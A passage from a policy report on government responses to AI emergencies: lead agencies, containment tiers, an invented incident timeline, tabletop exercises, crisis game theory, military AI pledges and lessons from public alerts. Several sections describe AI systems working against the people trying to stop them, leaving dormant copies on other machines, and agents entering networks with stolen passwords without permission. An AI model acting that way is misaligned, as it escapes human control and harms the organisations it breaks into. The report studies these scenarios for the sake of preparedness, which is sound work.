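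In the United States, several bodies have some claim to lead. CNAS would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, with a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The kill-switch bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security decide on a shutdown. The White House has also set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. Joint leadership is sensible for writing a plan but poor for running a response, because two leaders can each assume that the other has made the decision.

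Grundy and Sadler are right that cyber plans leave gaps, but a separate AI plan could delay the response. In the first hours officials can see what has stopped working but usually can't see why, so they might argue about whether the AI plan applies while the damage spreads. Many of the incidents people expect soonest are break-ins, which cyber agencies already know how to handle. It is probably better to keep one plan that names a default lead for any incident that might involve AI and lists the AI specialists to call. The default lead would run the response until someone with the authority to transfer it hands it to another body in writing.

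### Containing the danger

Companies are the first able to contain an incident. The developer can halt its model, and cloud companies and network operators can suspend customers under their own contracts. A government without special powers can only ask them to act, which may be enough when the company agrees that something is wrong.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that a runaway AI system depends on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, and that containment works by cutting off one or more of them. For accidental loss of control, where systems interact too fast for people to follow, it recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically. For adversarial loss of control, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, it recommends measures that officials authorise one at a time and keep in force until they have verified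 that the danger is over.

| Severity class | If accidental | If adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic stops, isolation of the software, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the target, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up the national network | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing power |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Cutting power and industrial production |

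The framework rests on reasoning and on analogies with stock exchanges and nuclear reactors, because nobody has yet had to respond to an AI emergency. Its main difficulty is that officials need to know whether the system is adversarial to choose a column. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his study and says the response should still work if they go badly, which looks optimistic. An official who is unsure could start with the accidental column, because circuit breakers are quick to reset and will also slow many adversarial systems. If the trouble comes back, the official could then escalate.

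The last class is itself dangerous, because cutting the power would endanger everyone who depends on medical equipment. A minister is unlikely to agree to it on the basis of a disputed log file. Gruetzemacher recommends building resilience through food stocks, medicine supplies and spare power capacity, which would make a shutdown less deadly and therefore easier to authorise. He also wants physical controls that no software can override, such as a manual way to shut down a power plant.

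He calls these measures politically tractable, and they probably are compared with a pause in AI development, though strengthening a national grid is slow and expensive. They would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are worth funding even if a government thinks loss of control is unlikely. His suggestion that visible resilience would deter an AI system from trying to take over is much more speculative.

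### Restoring services and standing down

Officials will come under pressure to reconnect everything as soon as the damage stops. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the cause brings the emergency back. After an accident, removing the cause may be as simple as disabling the feature that let the systems interact. It may be harder with an adversarial system, which might have left dormant copies on other machines.

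Staff can limit this danger by reconnecting a few systems first. If hidden copies remain on one system in ten and become active on reconnection, reconnecting ten systems has a 65% chance of exposing at least one, and reconnecting twenty has an 88% chance. The hospital should probably wait for a later batch, even though its staff will ask to go first, unless it can't treat patients without its systems.

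The June order in the United States ended in stages. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a system for checking users' nationality, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved organisations. No government seems to have settled who certifies that a system is safe to reconnect after a loss of control, and on what evidence. One British proposal touches on this question. Eleven MPs backed a plan, which the government has not endorsed, to let a minister switch off data centres or AI systems that pose a significant risk, Computer Weekly reports. Data centres would need monitoring and other safeguards before they reopened, and their operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, according to TechRound.

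Standing down means ending emergency powers and returning borrowed staff to their usual jobs. The easiest way to ensure this happens is to set an end date when declaring the emergency. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after 30 days, so ministers have to make new ones to continue. For an AI incident, where facts change by the hour, a first declaration might last a day. CNAS also recommends a standing mechanism for reviewing incidents afterwards, which is easier to set up before an incident gives anyone a reason to hide mistakes.

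### The first 24 hours of an invented incident

In this example, a country has an AI institute with technical skill but no powers, and a cyber agency that can demand information from companies once it declares a national incident. A company sells AI agents that maintain other firms' software. Some of the agents begin using stolen passwords to enter systems without permission, and the number of organisations affected doubles every four hours until somebody contains the agents.

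| Hour | What happens | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's monitoring shows agents inside a water company's network | 5 |
| 1 | The developer stops the agents on its own servers, but others are running on cloud machines rented in customers' names | 6 |
| 2 | The developer calls the AI institute, which asks for the logs. The developer's lawyers won't release customer data without a legal demand | 7 |
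| 3 | The institute asks the cyber agency to make the demand. The agency must declare a national incident first, and its rules require the institute to confirm the cause before it does | 8 |
| 11 | A hospital loses its booking system and calls the cabinet office. The duty officer there puts both bodies on one call, makes the agency the lead and tells it to declare | 34 |
| 13 | The logs arrive | 48 |
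| 15 | The institute confirms that the agents are acting without a human attacker | 67 |
| 16 | Cloud companies suspend the rented machines, and the break-ins stop | 80 |
| 20 | Staff change the stolen passwords and search for remaining copies | 80 |
| 24 | The agency reconnects the first ten systems and extends the declaration for a day | 80 |

From hour 3 to hour 11, the institute couldn't confirm the cause without the logs, and the agency couldn't demand the logs until the institute had confirmed the cause. Both had acted promptly and followed the rules. Without this eight-hour delay, the break-ins would have stopped at hour 8, with 20 organisations affected instead of 80.

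A reporting deadline would not have helped. If California's rule applied, the developer could have waited until hour 24 to report. By then, the agents would have reached 320 organisations if nobody had stopped them. The rule might not have applied, because a break-in at a water company does not necessarily put anyone in imminent danger of death.

The simplest remedy is a provisional declaration, which the agency can make on suspicion. It might last 12 hours and allow the agency only to demand information, so a false alarm would take up an evening of some lawyers' time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breaches follows similar logic. Companies will object to handing over customer data on a suspicion, and the law should limit what the agency may do with it.

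Under a second remedy, which needs no new law, a body that has waited an hour for another body calls the cabinet office's duty officer, who can decide between them. In the example, this would have cut the wait from eight hours to one and stopped the break-ins at hour 9, with about 24 organisations affected.

### Rehearsing the response

Reading the two bodies' rules side by side would have revealed the loop, but people rarely do that. A tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis, is a cheap way to find such loops.

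The players in an exercise should be the people who would be on duty in a real emergency, including the developer's night engineer and someone from a cloud company. If directors play instead, the exercise will test people who would be asleep when the decisions had to be made. Each player gets only the information they would have in reality. A separate team writes the events and introduces them at set times. Observers record when each decision was made, who made it, and what that person was waiting for beforehand, which shows whether people were waiting for each other in a loop.

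Some events should make the players' normal habits fail. The developer's lawyers might refuse to release the logs. A second company might report the same symptoms, which turn out to have an innocent cause. Or the software that summarises incoming reports for the duty officer might run on the suspect model, so staff have to read the reports themselves.

Observers can measure the time from the first alert to five points: the call to the government, the declaration, the naming of a lead, the first legal demand and the order to contain. Planners should set targets for these times beforehand. In the invented incident, the declaration came nine hours after the first call, and a target of one hour would have made the delay obvious. Each exercise is only one observation, so a faster time in the second exercise may reflect an easier script rather than an improvement.

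The exercise achieves little if nobody fixes the faults it reveals. Each fault needs a named owner and a deadline. The planners should then run the same event again with a different shift, because the first shift may do better the second time simply by remembering the answer.

There is little public evidence about how such exercises turn out. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two with elements of a loss of control, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that they revealed a gap in what participants knew and believed about the consequences. That finding concerns awareness and doesn't show how long a government's own officials would take to name a lead. No government seems to have published decision times for an AI emergency. CNAS wants regular exercises that bring together officials, companies and non-profit groups. Somani and colleagues want developers to train regularly on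 their own procedures for raising an alarm.

Companies have also been preparing for a crisis, though perhaps for its political aftermath. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Curi wrote that the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI said that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

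OpenAI's exercises may well cover the technical response too, but the companies have not published results, so a government can't assume they do, though it can ask to take part. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. This is a guess by people who have commercial interests at stake, but who also see the newest models first.

A planner can test the plan this week by telephoning every number on the emergency contact list at two in the morning. The plan is not ready if a third of the calls go unanswered, or if the cyber agency and the institute each say that AI incidents are the other's responsibility. It is also a bad sign if the briefing for an exercise names the lead body, because the players then never have to settle who is in charge, the question that would delay them most.

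## Coordinating with rival and allied states

A government that has settled who is in charge at home still has to guess what a rival's commanders will do. The rival's software may be producing warnings too, and one side's precautions can trigger the other side's alarms. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, neighbouring governments had to decide how to respond before they knew whether the exercises were a political signal, a threat or preparations for war. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore university, uses this case to argue that AI speeds up warning more than it speeds up understanding. Software can flag unusual ship movements in seconds, but people may need days to work out the reason for them, and during that time acting often feels safer than doing nothing.

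### The waiting game

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have software that reports the other may be about to attack and recommends striking first. Each government can act at once or wait for people to verify the warning. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B waits | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4 for each | 0 for A, 3 for B |
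| A acts | 3 for A, 0 for B | 2 for each |

Both governments prefer peace even to a successful first strike, so A would wait if it were sure that B would. But A does worst if it waits while B attacks. A's choice therefore depends on p, the probability that B waits.

If p is the probability A assigns to B waiting, then waiting is worth 4p to A on average, and attacking is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Waiting is at least as good as attacking only when p is at least 2/3. If A thinks B is 60% likely to wait, A does better by attacking (2.6 against 2.4), even though neither side wants a war and both warnings may be false.

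The quality of B's oversight affects p. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B's software is recommending a strike, and that B's officers would follow such advice 80% of the time. The chance that B waits is then 60%, and A attacks. If A thought B's officers would follow the advice only half the time, the chance would be 75%, and A would wait. Good oversight in one country can therefore protect its rival too, but it makes the rival less likely to attack only if the rival knows about it.

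### Measures that make waiting safer

Submarines and mobile missile launchers are hard to destroy in a first strike. If B has such forces, an attack leaves it able to respond, and its payoff for waiting while A acts might rise from 0 to 1. Waiting is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and the threshold falls to 1/2. The other payoffs matter too:

| What changes | Lowest p at which waiting is best | A real measure with this effect |
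|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | |
| Waiting and being attacked: 0 to 1 | 1/2 | Forces and command posts that survive a first strike |
| Attacking a side that waits: 3 to 2 | 1/2 | Spreading ships and aircraft out, so that a surprise attack destroys fewer |
| Both waiting: 4 to 5 | 1/2 | Trade that both sides would lose in a war |
| Both acting: 2 to 3 | 3/4 | Defences that make a war look survivable |

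The last row shows that a measure can reduce the damage from a war and still make one more likely. A hotline instead raises p without changing the payoffs. If a call raises A's estimate of the chance that B will wait from 60% to 70%, A will wait.

Software can also make waiting more dangerous for the other side without anyone intending it. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear-policy scholar, described an example to Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). An American long-range missile with a conventional warhead fails to launch at a Chinese target, so a battle-management system chooses a submarine just off the coast instead. The choice is efficient, but it might leave China seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear.

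### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that neither side wants to attack. If attacking a side that waits were worth 5 instead of 3, attacking would be best whatever the other side did, and no hotline could change that. The target would have to make an attack more damaging to the attacker.

Appearing too cautious can invite such an attack. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes an exercise in which China blocked American ships from helping a disabled destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. One American team was human and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4. China backed down against the human team, which stood firm, but invaded Taiwan when it faced the more cautious AI. This was only one exercise, so chance or the players' personalities may explain the difference.

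Governments have many options between waiting and attacking, such as waking advisers, moving a satellite, sending ships or consulting allies. RSIS suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments, and whether it narrows later choices. Calling in extra analysts is discreet and reversible, creates no commitments, and leaves later choices open. Sending a destroyer is visible to others and may raise the other concerns too. Software that ranks responses could show the answers to these questions beside each option, though officials would have to supply many of them.

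The model also has only one round, while a crisis usually has many. A government that waits once and isn't attacked has some reason to trust its rival next time. Fear, domestic politics and allies can change the choice, which is why researchers also study how people behave in simulated crises.

### Schneider's crisis games

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, devised a nuclear crisis game in 2018. According to RSN's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, people including former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played it 115 times.

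In a 2023 paper, Schneider and two colleagues reported on games in which some groups could exploit a weakness in the computer networks that controlled the opponent's nuclear weapons, and many did. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. With the original payoffs above, a rival that was 79% sure of its opponent's restraint would still do better to wait. But few real leaders would find a one-in-five risk of nuclear attack reassuring, and they could hardly be sure of the figure.

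Keating took part in a later Schneider game, set in May 2026, in which he and other American policy specialists played senior Chinese military leaders. With American and Chinese ships crowded around Taiwan, a commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the fleet's defences and fire at threats. It had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. (If each judgement had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 judgements would be about 64%.) The players switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of the crew. The United States moved closer to a formal alliance with Taiwan, and China and the United States came close to war.

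All the groups in that game kept the requirement for human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. This is encouraging evidence about what people choose when they have time to discuss it. The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how often such accidents would happen. It does show that requiring approval works only as well as the system is engineered to enforce it. The malfunction also posed a problem for the other government, because the Americans could not easily tell whether it was accidental or ordered.

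### Threats backed by automation

A government might give up some human control on purpose to make its threats more convincing. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing a nuclear launch decision to a computer would have a similar effect.

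In the studies, British participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, then an explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Some read a version of the threat in which Putin kept control of the launch, while others read one in which an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the forbidden action. The members of Parliament in the third study read both explicit versions, in random order.

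The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left people in control.

| Sample | Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | People were less willing to cross it | An accidental launch seemed more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
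| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | Yes, slightly | No clear difference |

Participants in the first study read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The later two studies left this sentence out, which made them harder tests. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35% of people thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also made the public more willing to raise military spending, which could later put the threatening state at a disadvantage.

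Members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the explicit threat was automated. Yet they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

The study gives some reason to worry that a leader might see automation as useful, though it is a survey about an imaginary war. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis that would be very hard to confirm, and automation adds no force to a threat if the other side doesn't believe the system is on.

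The larger problem for such a leader is that the crisis may not be a game of chicken. In the waiting game, a government that commits to acting gives its rival a reason to act too, because the rival then gets 2 by acting and 0 by waiting. The same announcement could win a game of chicken but start a war in a waiting game, and leaders may not know which game they are in.

Automation can also serve a defensive purpose. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, that monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Leaders who trust such a system have less need to launch on an early warning, because their forces could retaliate even if the leaders were killed. But the system could start a war by accident, and submarines that can survive a first strike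 offer much of the same benefit without handing the decision to a machine.

### What states have agreed

States have produced several pledges, most of them voluntary.

| Agreement | Who joined | Legal force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | None | No means of checking compliance |
| REAIM summit texts, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | About 60 states in 2024 and 35 in 2026 | None | Neither the United States nor China joined the 2026 text |
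| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | None | Leaves out machine warnings and advice |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | A political promise | The announcement did not define an incident |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | None | No explanation of how it will work |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 states | Undecided | Any text is at least two years away |

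The American-led Political Declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It asks states to test their systems, train staff to guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An earlier draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version dropped this.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first summit's text, in The Hague, but not the second's, in Seoul, which covered human control over nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States declined to sign. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, describes the two countries as apparently disengaged from many such efforts.

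In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who approved a launch on a machine's recommendation, with four minutes to decide and no independent evidence, would still satisfy that statement. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, American law also calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions. But in September 2025 Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that he could find no standing Pentagon guidance on how AI should or should not be used in nuclear command (*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, 2025).

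After a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American government said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep people in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. The word "major" could matter a great deal, because commanders might regard the defence of one ship as routine, and that decision nearly started a war in Schneider's game.

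The UN talks have the best chance of producing binding law, but progress is slow because every party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons must agree. On 21 November 2026 the parties failed to approve negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to one. The conference gave government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

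Even a strong treaty would probably leave the same gap as the Pentagon's directive, because the UN's definition of autonomous weapons also excludes software that only recommends targets. Three days after the conference, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should take hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). That wording is broad enough to include machine advice, and future negotiators could use it.

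### What cooperation needs in practice

States most urgently need quick notice when a machine causes an accident. In Schneider's game, an early message saying that nobody had ordered the shot might have helped calm the Americans. But a government that had attacked deliberately could send the same message. The notice would be more convincing if it reported actions the other side could observe, such as the sender switching off its fleet's automated defences and moving its ships back.

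Governments may hesitate to send a notice that could be read as admitting fault. They could agree beforehand that a notice admits no fault, as the EU code does for AI companies. Such notices have a precedent in a 1971 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other immediately about certain nuclear accidents.

A notice also has to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a possible missile attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

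Agreeing on terms in advance would save time during a call. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that when the two countries announced their incident channel, the American text referred to "SI" ("super intelligence") and the Chinese text to "AI". The White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI and said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). An official who didn't know this might think the channel covered only machines far more capable than people. The two governments could avoid this misunderstanding by listing the events that require a call, such as an AI system firing without an order or entering a military network.

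Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a teleprinter link, and operators tested it every hour. But even when a line works, someone with authority may not answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

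In a useful test of a hotline, one side would call unexpectedly and measure how long it took to reach someone who could order forces to hold fire. If that took 25 minutes, the hotline would be almost useless during a missile warning, though it could still help after an accident at sea. A government should also worry if its rival answers every scheduled test but none of the surprise calls.

Sharing technical facts is harder, because an enemy who knows how a system fails can exploit the weakness. Governments could still say whether a system can fire by itself and who must approve a shot, while keeping its training data and known blind spots secret. This would not prove anything, since software can be changed in minutes, but the other side's analysts would work from fewer wrong guesses.

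Finally, officials can draft an agreement before anyone is ready to sign it. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limited hydrofluorocarbons and had a full draft years before governments were willing to adopt it. Chatham House recommends settling the main duties in advance, dividing the text into parts that states can match to the crisis, and using existing bodies to enforce it. A draft on AI accidents could have separate parts on notice, a short pause in using the system, and a joint investigation. After an accident, two rivals might accept a 24-hour pause even if they still refused an investigation.

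### Whether a crisis makes agreement easier

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. The hotline's origin supports this, since the Cuban missile crisis convinced both sides that they needed a better way to communicate. The events of 2026 also partly fit. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, prominent people called for tougher regulation, and in September the United States and China agreed on an incident channel. The timing doesn't prove that the break-in led to the agreement, because the two leaders were also meeting about trade and military matters.

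A crisis can also make a rivalry worse. Chatham House acknowledges that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 deepened political division and weakened the basis for a better response next time. The American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 caused a diplomatic crisis even though relations were fairly friendly. Today a similar mistake would involve a much stronger Chinese military, and possibly software whose behaviour neither side could fully explain. Examples of successful agreements also tend to come from crises that ended without a war, and a worse crisis might leave nobody able to negotiate.

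Whether an AI disaster leads rival states to cooperate probably depends largely on whom people blame. If an AI system harms its own country, or several countries at once, governments can treat it as a common danger. If one country's system kills another's soldiers, the victims' government will face demands for revenge before the facts are clear. This is a strong reason to draft agreements now rather than wait for a crisis to bring them about. The Kigali draft shows that preparation helps once politics allows a deal, but not that a disaster will reliably change the politics.

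Chatham House also recommends joint investigations, because a shared account of the cause makes agreement easier. Allies can run them through their AI safety institutes and intelligence partnerships. Rivals are unlikely to accept each other's findings, so they would need to choose a neutral investigator beforehand. The investigation might still fail if either side refused to release its logs.

### How allies can share one machine's advice

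Allies often follow different rules, even though they trust each other more than rivals do. Keating reports that the United States has used Maven to pass dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukrainian forces, and NATO bought a version of the system in 2025. The same recommendation may therefore reach officers from countries with different treaty duties, limits on civilian harm and rules about who may approve a strike.

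Allies could share the evidence and let each country approve what its own forces do. Coalitions already work this way in air campaigns, where a national representative can refuse to let that country's aircraft strike a target. The country supplying the target should attach the age and origin of the evidence and any unanswered objection, because the receiving country may not have access to the original files. Otherwise, an error like the one at Minab could spread from one country's database to several others.

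For a joint operation, the simplest rule is to apply the strictest standard among the countries taking part. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, and the rules of three allies allow 90, 80 and 60 of them. Under the strictest standard, a joint force could strike at most 60. Commanders may find this too restrictive and assign each target to an ally whose rules permit it, which would allow at least 90. That can be lawful when the countries' obligations differ. But if one ally rejected a target because the evidence was poor, giving it to another would only bypass the check on evidence. An ally assigned a target therefore needs to know why any other ally rejected it.

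Approvals from several countries add little protection if every officer reads the same machine output, so at least one ally should confirm the target with its own satellite or another independent source. Allies should also agree before a crisis whether to review in sequence or simultaneously. If three countries each need 20 minutes, their reviews take an hour in sequence but 20 minutes if done simultaneously.

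Governments also need to decide how widely to consult. RSIS points out that consultation can reassure partners but also convince an opponent that a larger coalition is preparing to fight. A quiet call between duty officers is less likely to cause alarm than an emergency summit. Allies can rehearse such calls using a recommended strike that one country's rules permit and another's forbid. If targets that one country has rejected keep reappearing on another's approved list with no record of the objection, the allies are sharing the machine's advice but not the work of checking it.

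## Informing the public and answering its objections

An evacuation works only if residents leave, however well governments coordinate. Residents also bear the consequences when the advice behind an order is wrong, and if enough of them reject a system, a government may have to stop using it. An institution therefore has to tell people what it knows and what part a machine played, correct its errors quickly, and offer a way to contest a decision.

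Suppose flood software recommends an evacuation route at 14:10. A useful message tells residents that the river may cover the main bridge within two hours, that they should leave by the northern road, that nobody has inspected the bridge yet, and that the next update will come at 14:40. It can end by explaining that software proposed the route and the duty officer approved it, which comes last because it is little help to somebody packing a car. But if officials leave this out and the route fails, people who learn about the software from a newspaper may suspect a cover-up.

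### Hawaii's false missile alert, 2018

Hawaii's emergency agency had prepared to send a missile warning but not to withdraw one. On the morning of 13 January 2018, a supervisor ran an unannounced drill by telephoning the day shift and playing a recording. The recording included the word "exercise" three times, but also the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One officer, who later said he had believed the attack was real, chose the live alert from a drop-down menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The incident involved no AI and no software recommendations.

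The times below come from the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, reprinted in All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Phones and broadcasters across Hawaii receive the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer who sent it receives it on his own phone |
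| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The agency tells the military's Pacific Command and the Honolulu police that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but corrects nothing for people who already have it |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | Staff decide which type of official message to use for a correction |
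| 8:31 | A supervisor logs in and starts to create it |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out through the alert system |

The agency discovered the mistake within two of the 38 minutes. It took another 18 to choose a type of message, and 14 passed between the supervisor's login and the correction. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said it sent the correction after getting authorisation from FEMA, the federal emergency agency. The FCC's timeline shows only that FEMA confirmed the choice of message at 8:30. Even if the agency needed permission, waiting for it accounts for only about three minutes of the delay. The governor reposted a correction on Twitter at 8:24, and MPR News (2018) reports that he blamed his delay on not knowing his password.

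The governor ordered a review, which Hara (2018) published a month later as *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*. Hara concluded that the delay occurred mainly because the agency had no system for responding to a false alert. Staff had to create a code for the correction during the confusion, and their checklist had no step for telling the press officer. Hara was a senior officer in the state's own defence department, but the federal regulator, the FCC, reached much the same conclusion. Federal rules had not helped, and the FCC later acknowledged that they did not specify that state alert plans should cover preventing and correcting false alerts.

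An agency can avoid most of this delay by writing the correction at the same time as the alert and putting both in the same menu. Hawaii could then have sent its correction at about 8:10, when it was already telling the military and the police that there was no missile. Requiring a second signature would probably have prevented the alert. McGinnis (2018) told the Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that only the officer who sent the alert had mistaken the drill for a real attack. The day supervisor might also have stopped him, but had expected the night shift to run the drill and was out of the room.

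The harm from the false alert may outlast the panic. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that it had damaged the credibility of alerts, and Hara thought it had severely reduced trust in the agency. Both claims are easy to believe, but they are officials' judgements rather than measurements of how many people ignored the next warning.

### Corrections when fakes are circulating

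Hawaii's first public correction of its false missile alert appeared on social media, where anyone can imitate an official message. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped briefly before the local fire department denied that anything had happened. The denial worked quickly, perhaps because reporters could look at the building, which they could not have done with a missile in flight. We also can't tell from this incident how people would treat a real warning after seeing dozens of fakes. That is hard to study because nobody can ethically test it in an emergency.

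If residents receive ten evacuation messages in a year and nine are real, a new message has a 90% chance of being real. If they receive nine real messages and nine fakes, the chance falls to 50%. Most people should still leave, because a wasted journey does much less harm than being caught in a flood. A fake correction to a real warning is more dangerous, since anyone who believes it will stay at home.

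An agency should send corrections through a channel that is hard to imitate. McGinnis recommended using the same systems that carried the false alert, along with any others available, which also reaches most of the people who saw the original. Residents need to know before a crisis where they can check whether a message is real. A telephone number is not enough, because Hawaii's lines became congested within minutes. Hara recommended websites built to handle a surge of visitors, and an agency can test one by simulating that traffic.

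### England's exam grades, 2020

The English exams regulator, Ofqual, had months to prepare the public, while Hawaii's agency had minutes. In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual developed a statistical model to calculate grades instead. The model was far simpler than modern AI. It mattered most for A levels, which English students take at about 18 and which largely decide university places.

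Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The model then predicted how many of each grade a school should receive, using the school's past results and adjusting for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams. If it predicted two A grades in chemistry, the student whom teachers had ranked third would normally get a B or lower, however good her work was. Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' estimates for small groups, because no model could reliably predict the grades of so few students.

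Ofqual had a good reason to adjust the estimates. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers had mostly predicted how students would perform on a good day. Using their estimates unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. It would also have favoured students with more generous teachers.

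Ofqual reported that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate. The other 36 in every 1,000 were at least two grades away, and a student can lose a university place over a single grade. The 96.4% figure measures agreement with teachers rather than accuracy, which nobody could measure because the exams never took place.

The Education Committee published an early warning, *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020), on 11 July. Its chair, Halfon (2020), wrote the day before results that the system could produce "a huge social injustice". Students received their A-level grades on 13 August, and protests followed. On 17 August the government said in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that the system had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Students would get their teacher's estimate, or the calculated grade if it was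 higher.

People judged the system by what it did to individual students, and a sound national average did not help someone who had lost a university place. The withdrawal does not show that teachers were more accurate than the model, and Ofqual's evidence suggests that many of them were too optimistic. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used somewhat different models and also had to abandon them, so a single technical mistake in the English model is unlikely to explain the withdrawal.

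The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of all four systems, found that the regulators had consulted widely. But where they tested whether people would accept the method, they asked mainly about the process and much less about its effect on individuals. They also did not publish full details before results day. Their reasons included that deadlines were tight, that they did not want to make students anxious, and that schools might change their estimates if they knew the method. In England the last reason no longer applied after schools had submitted their estimates in June. Ofqual could have spent the next two months showing people what the model would do to a student like the one ranked third in chemistry.

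### A way to contest a decision

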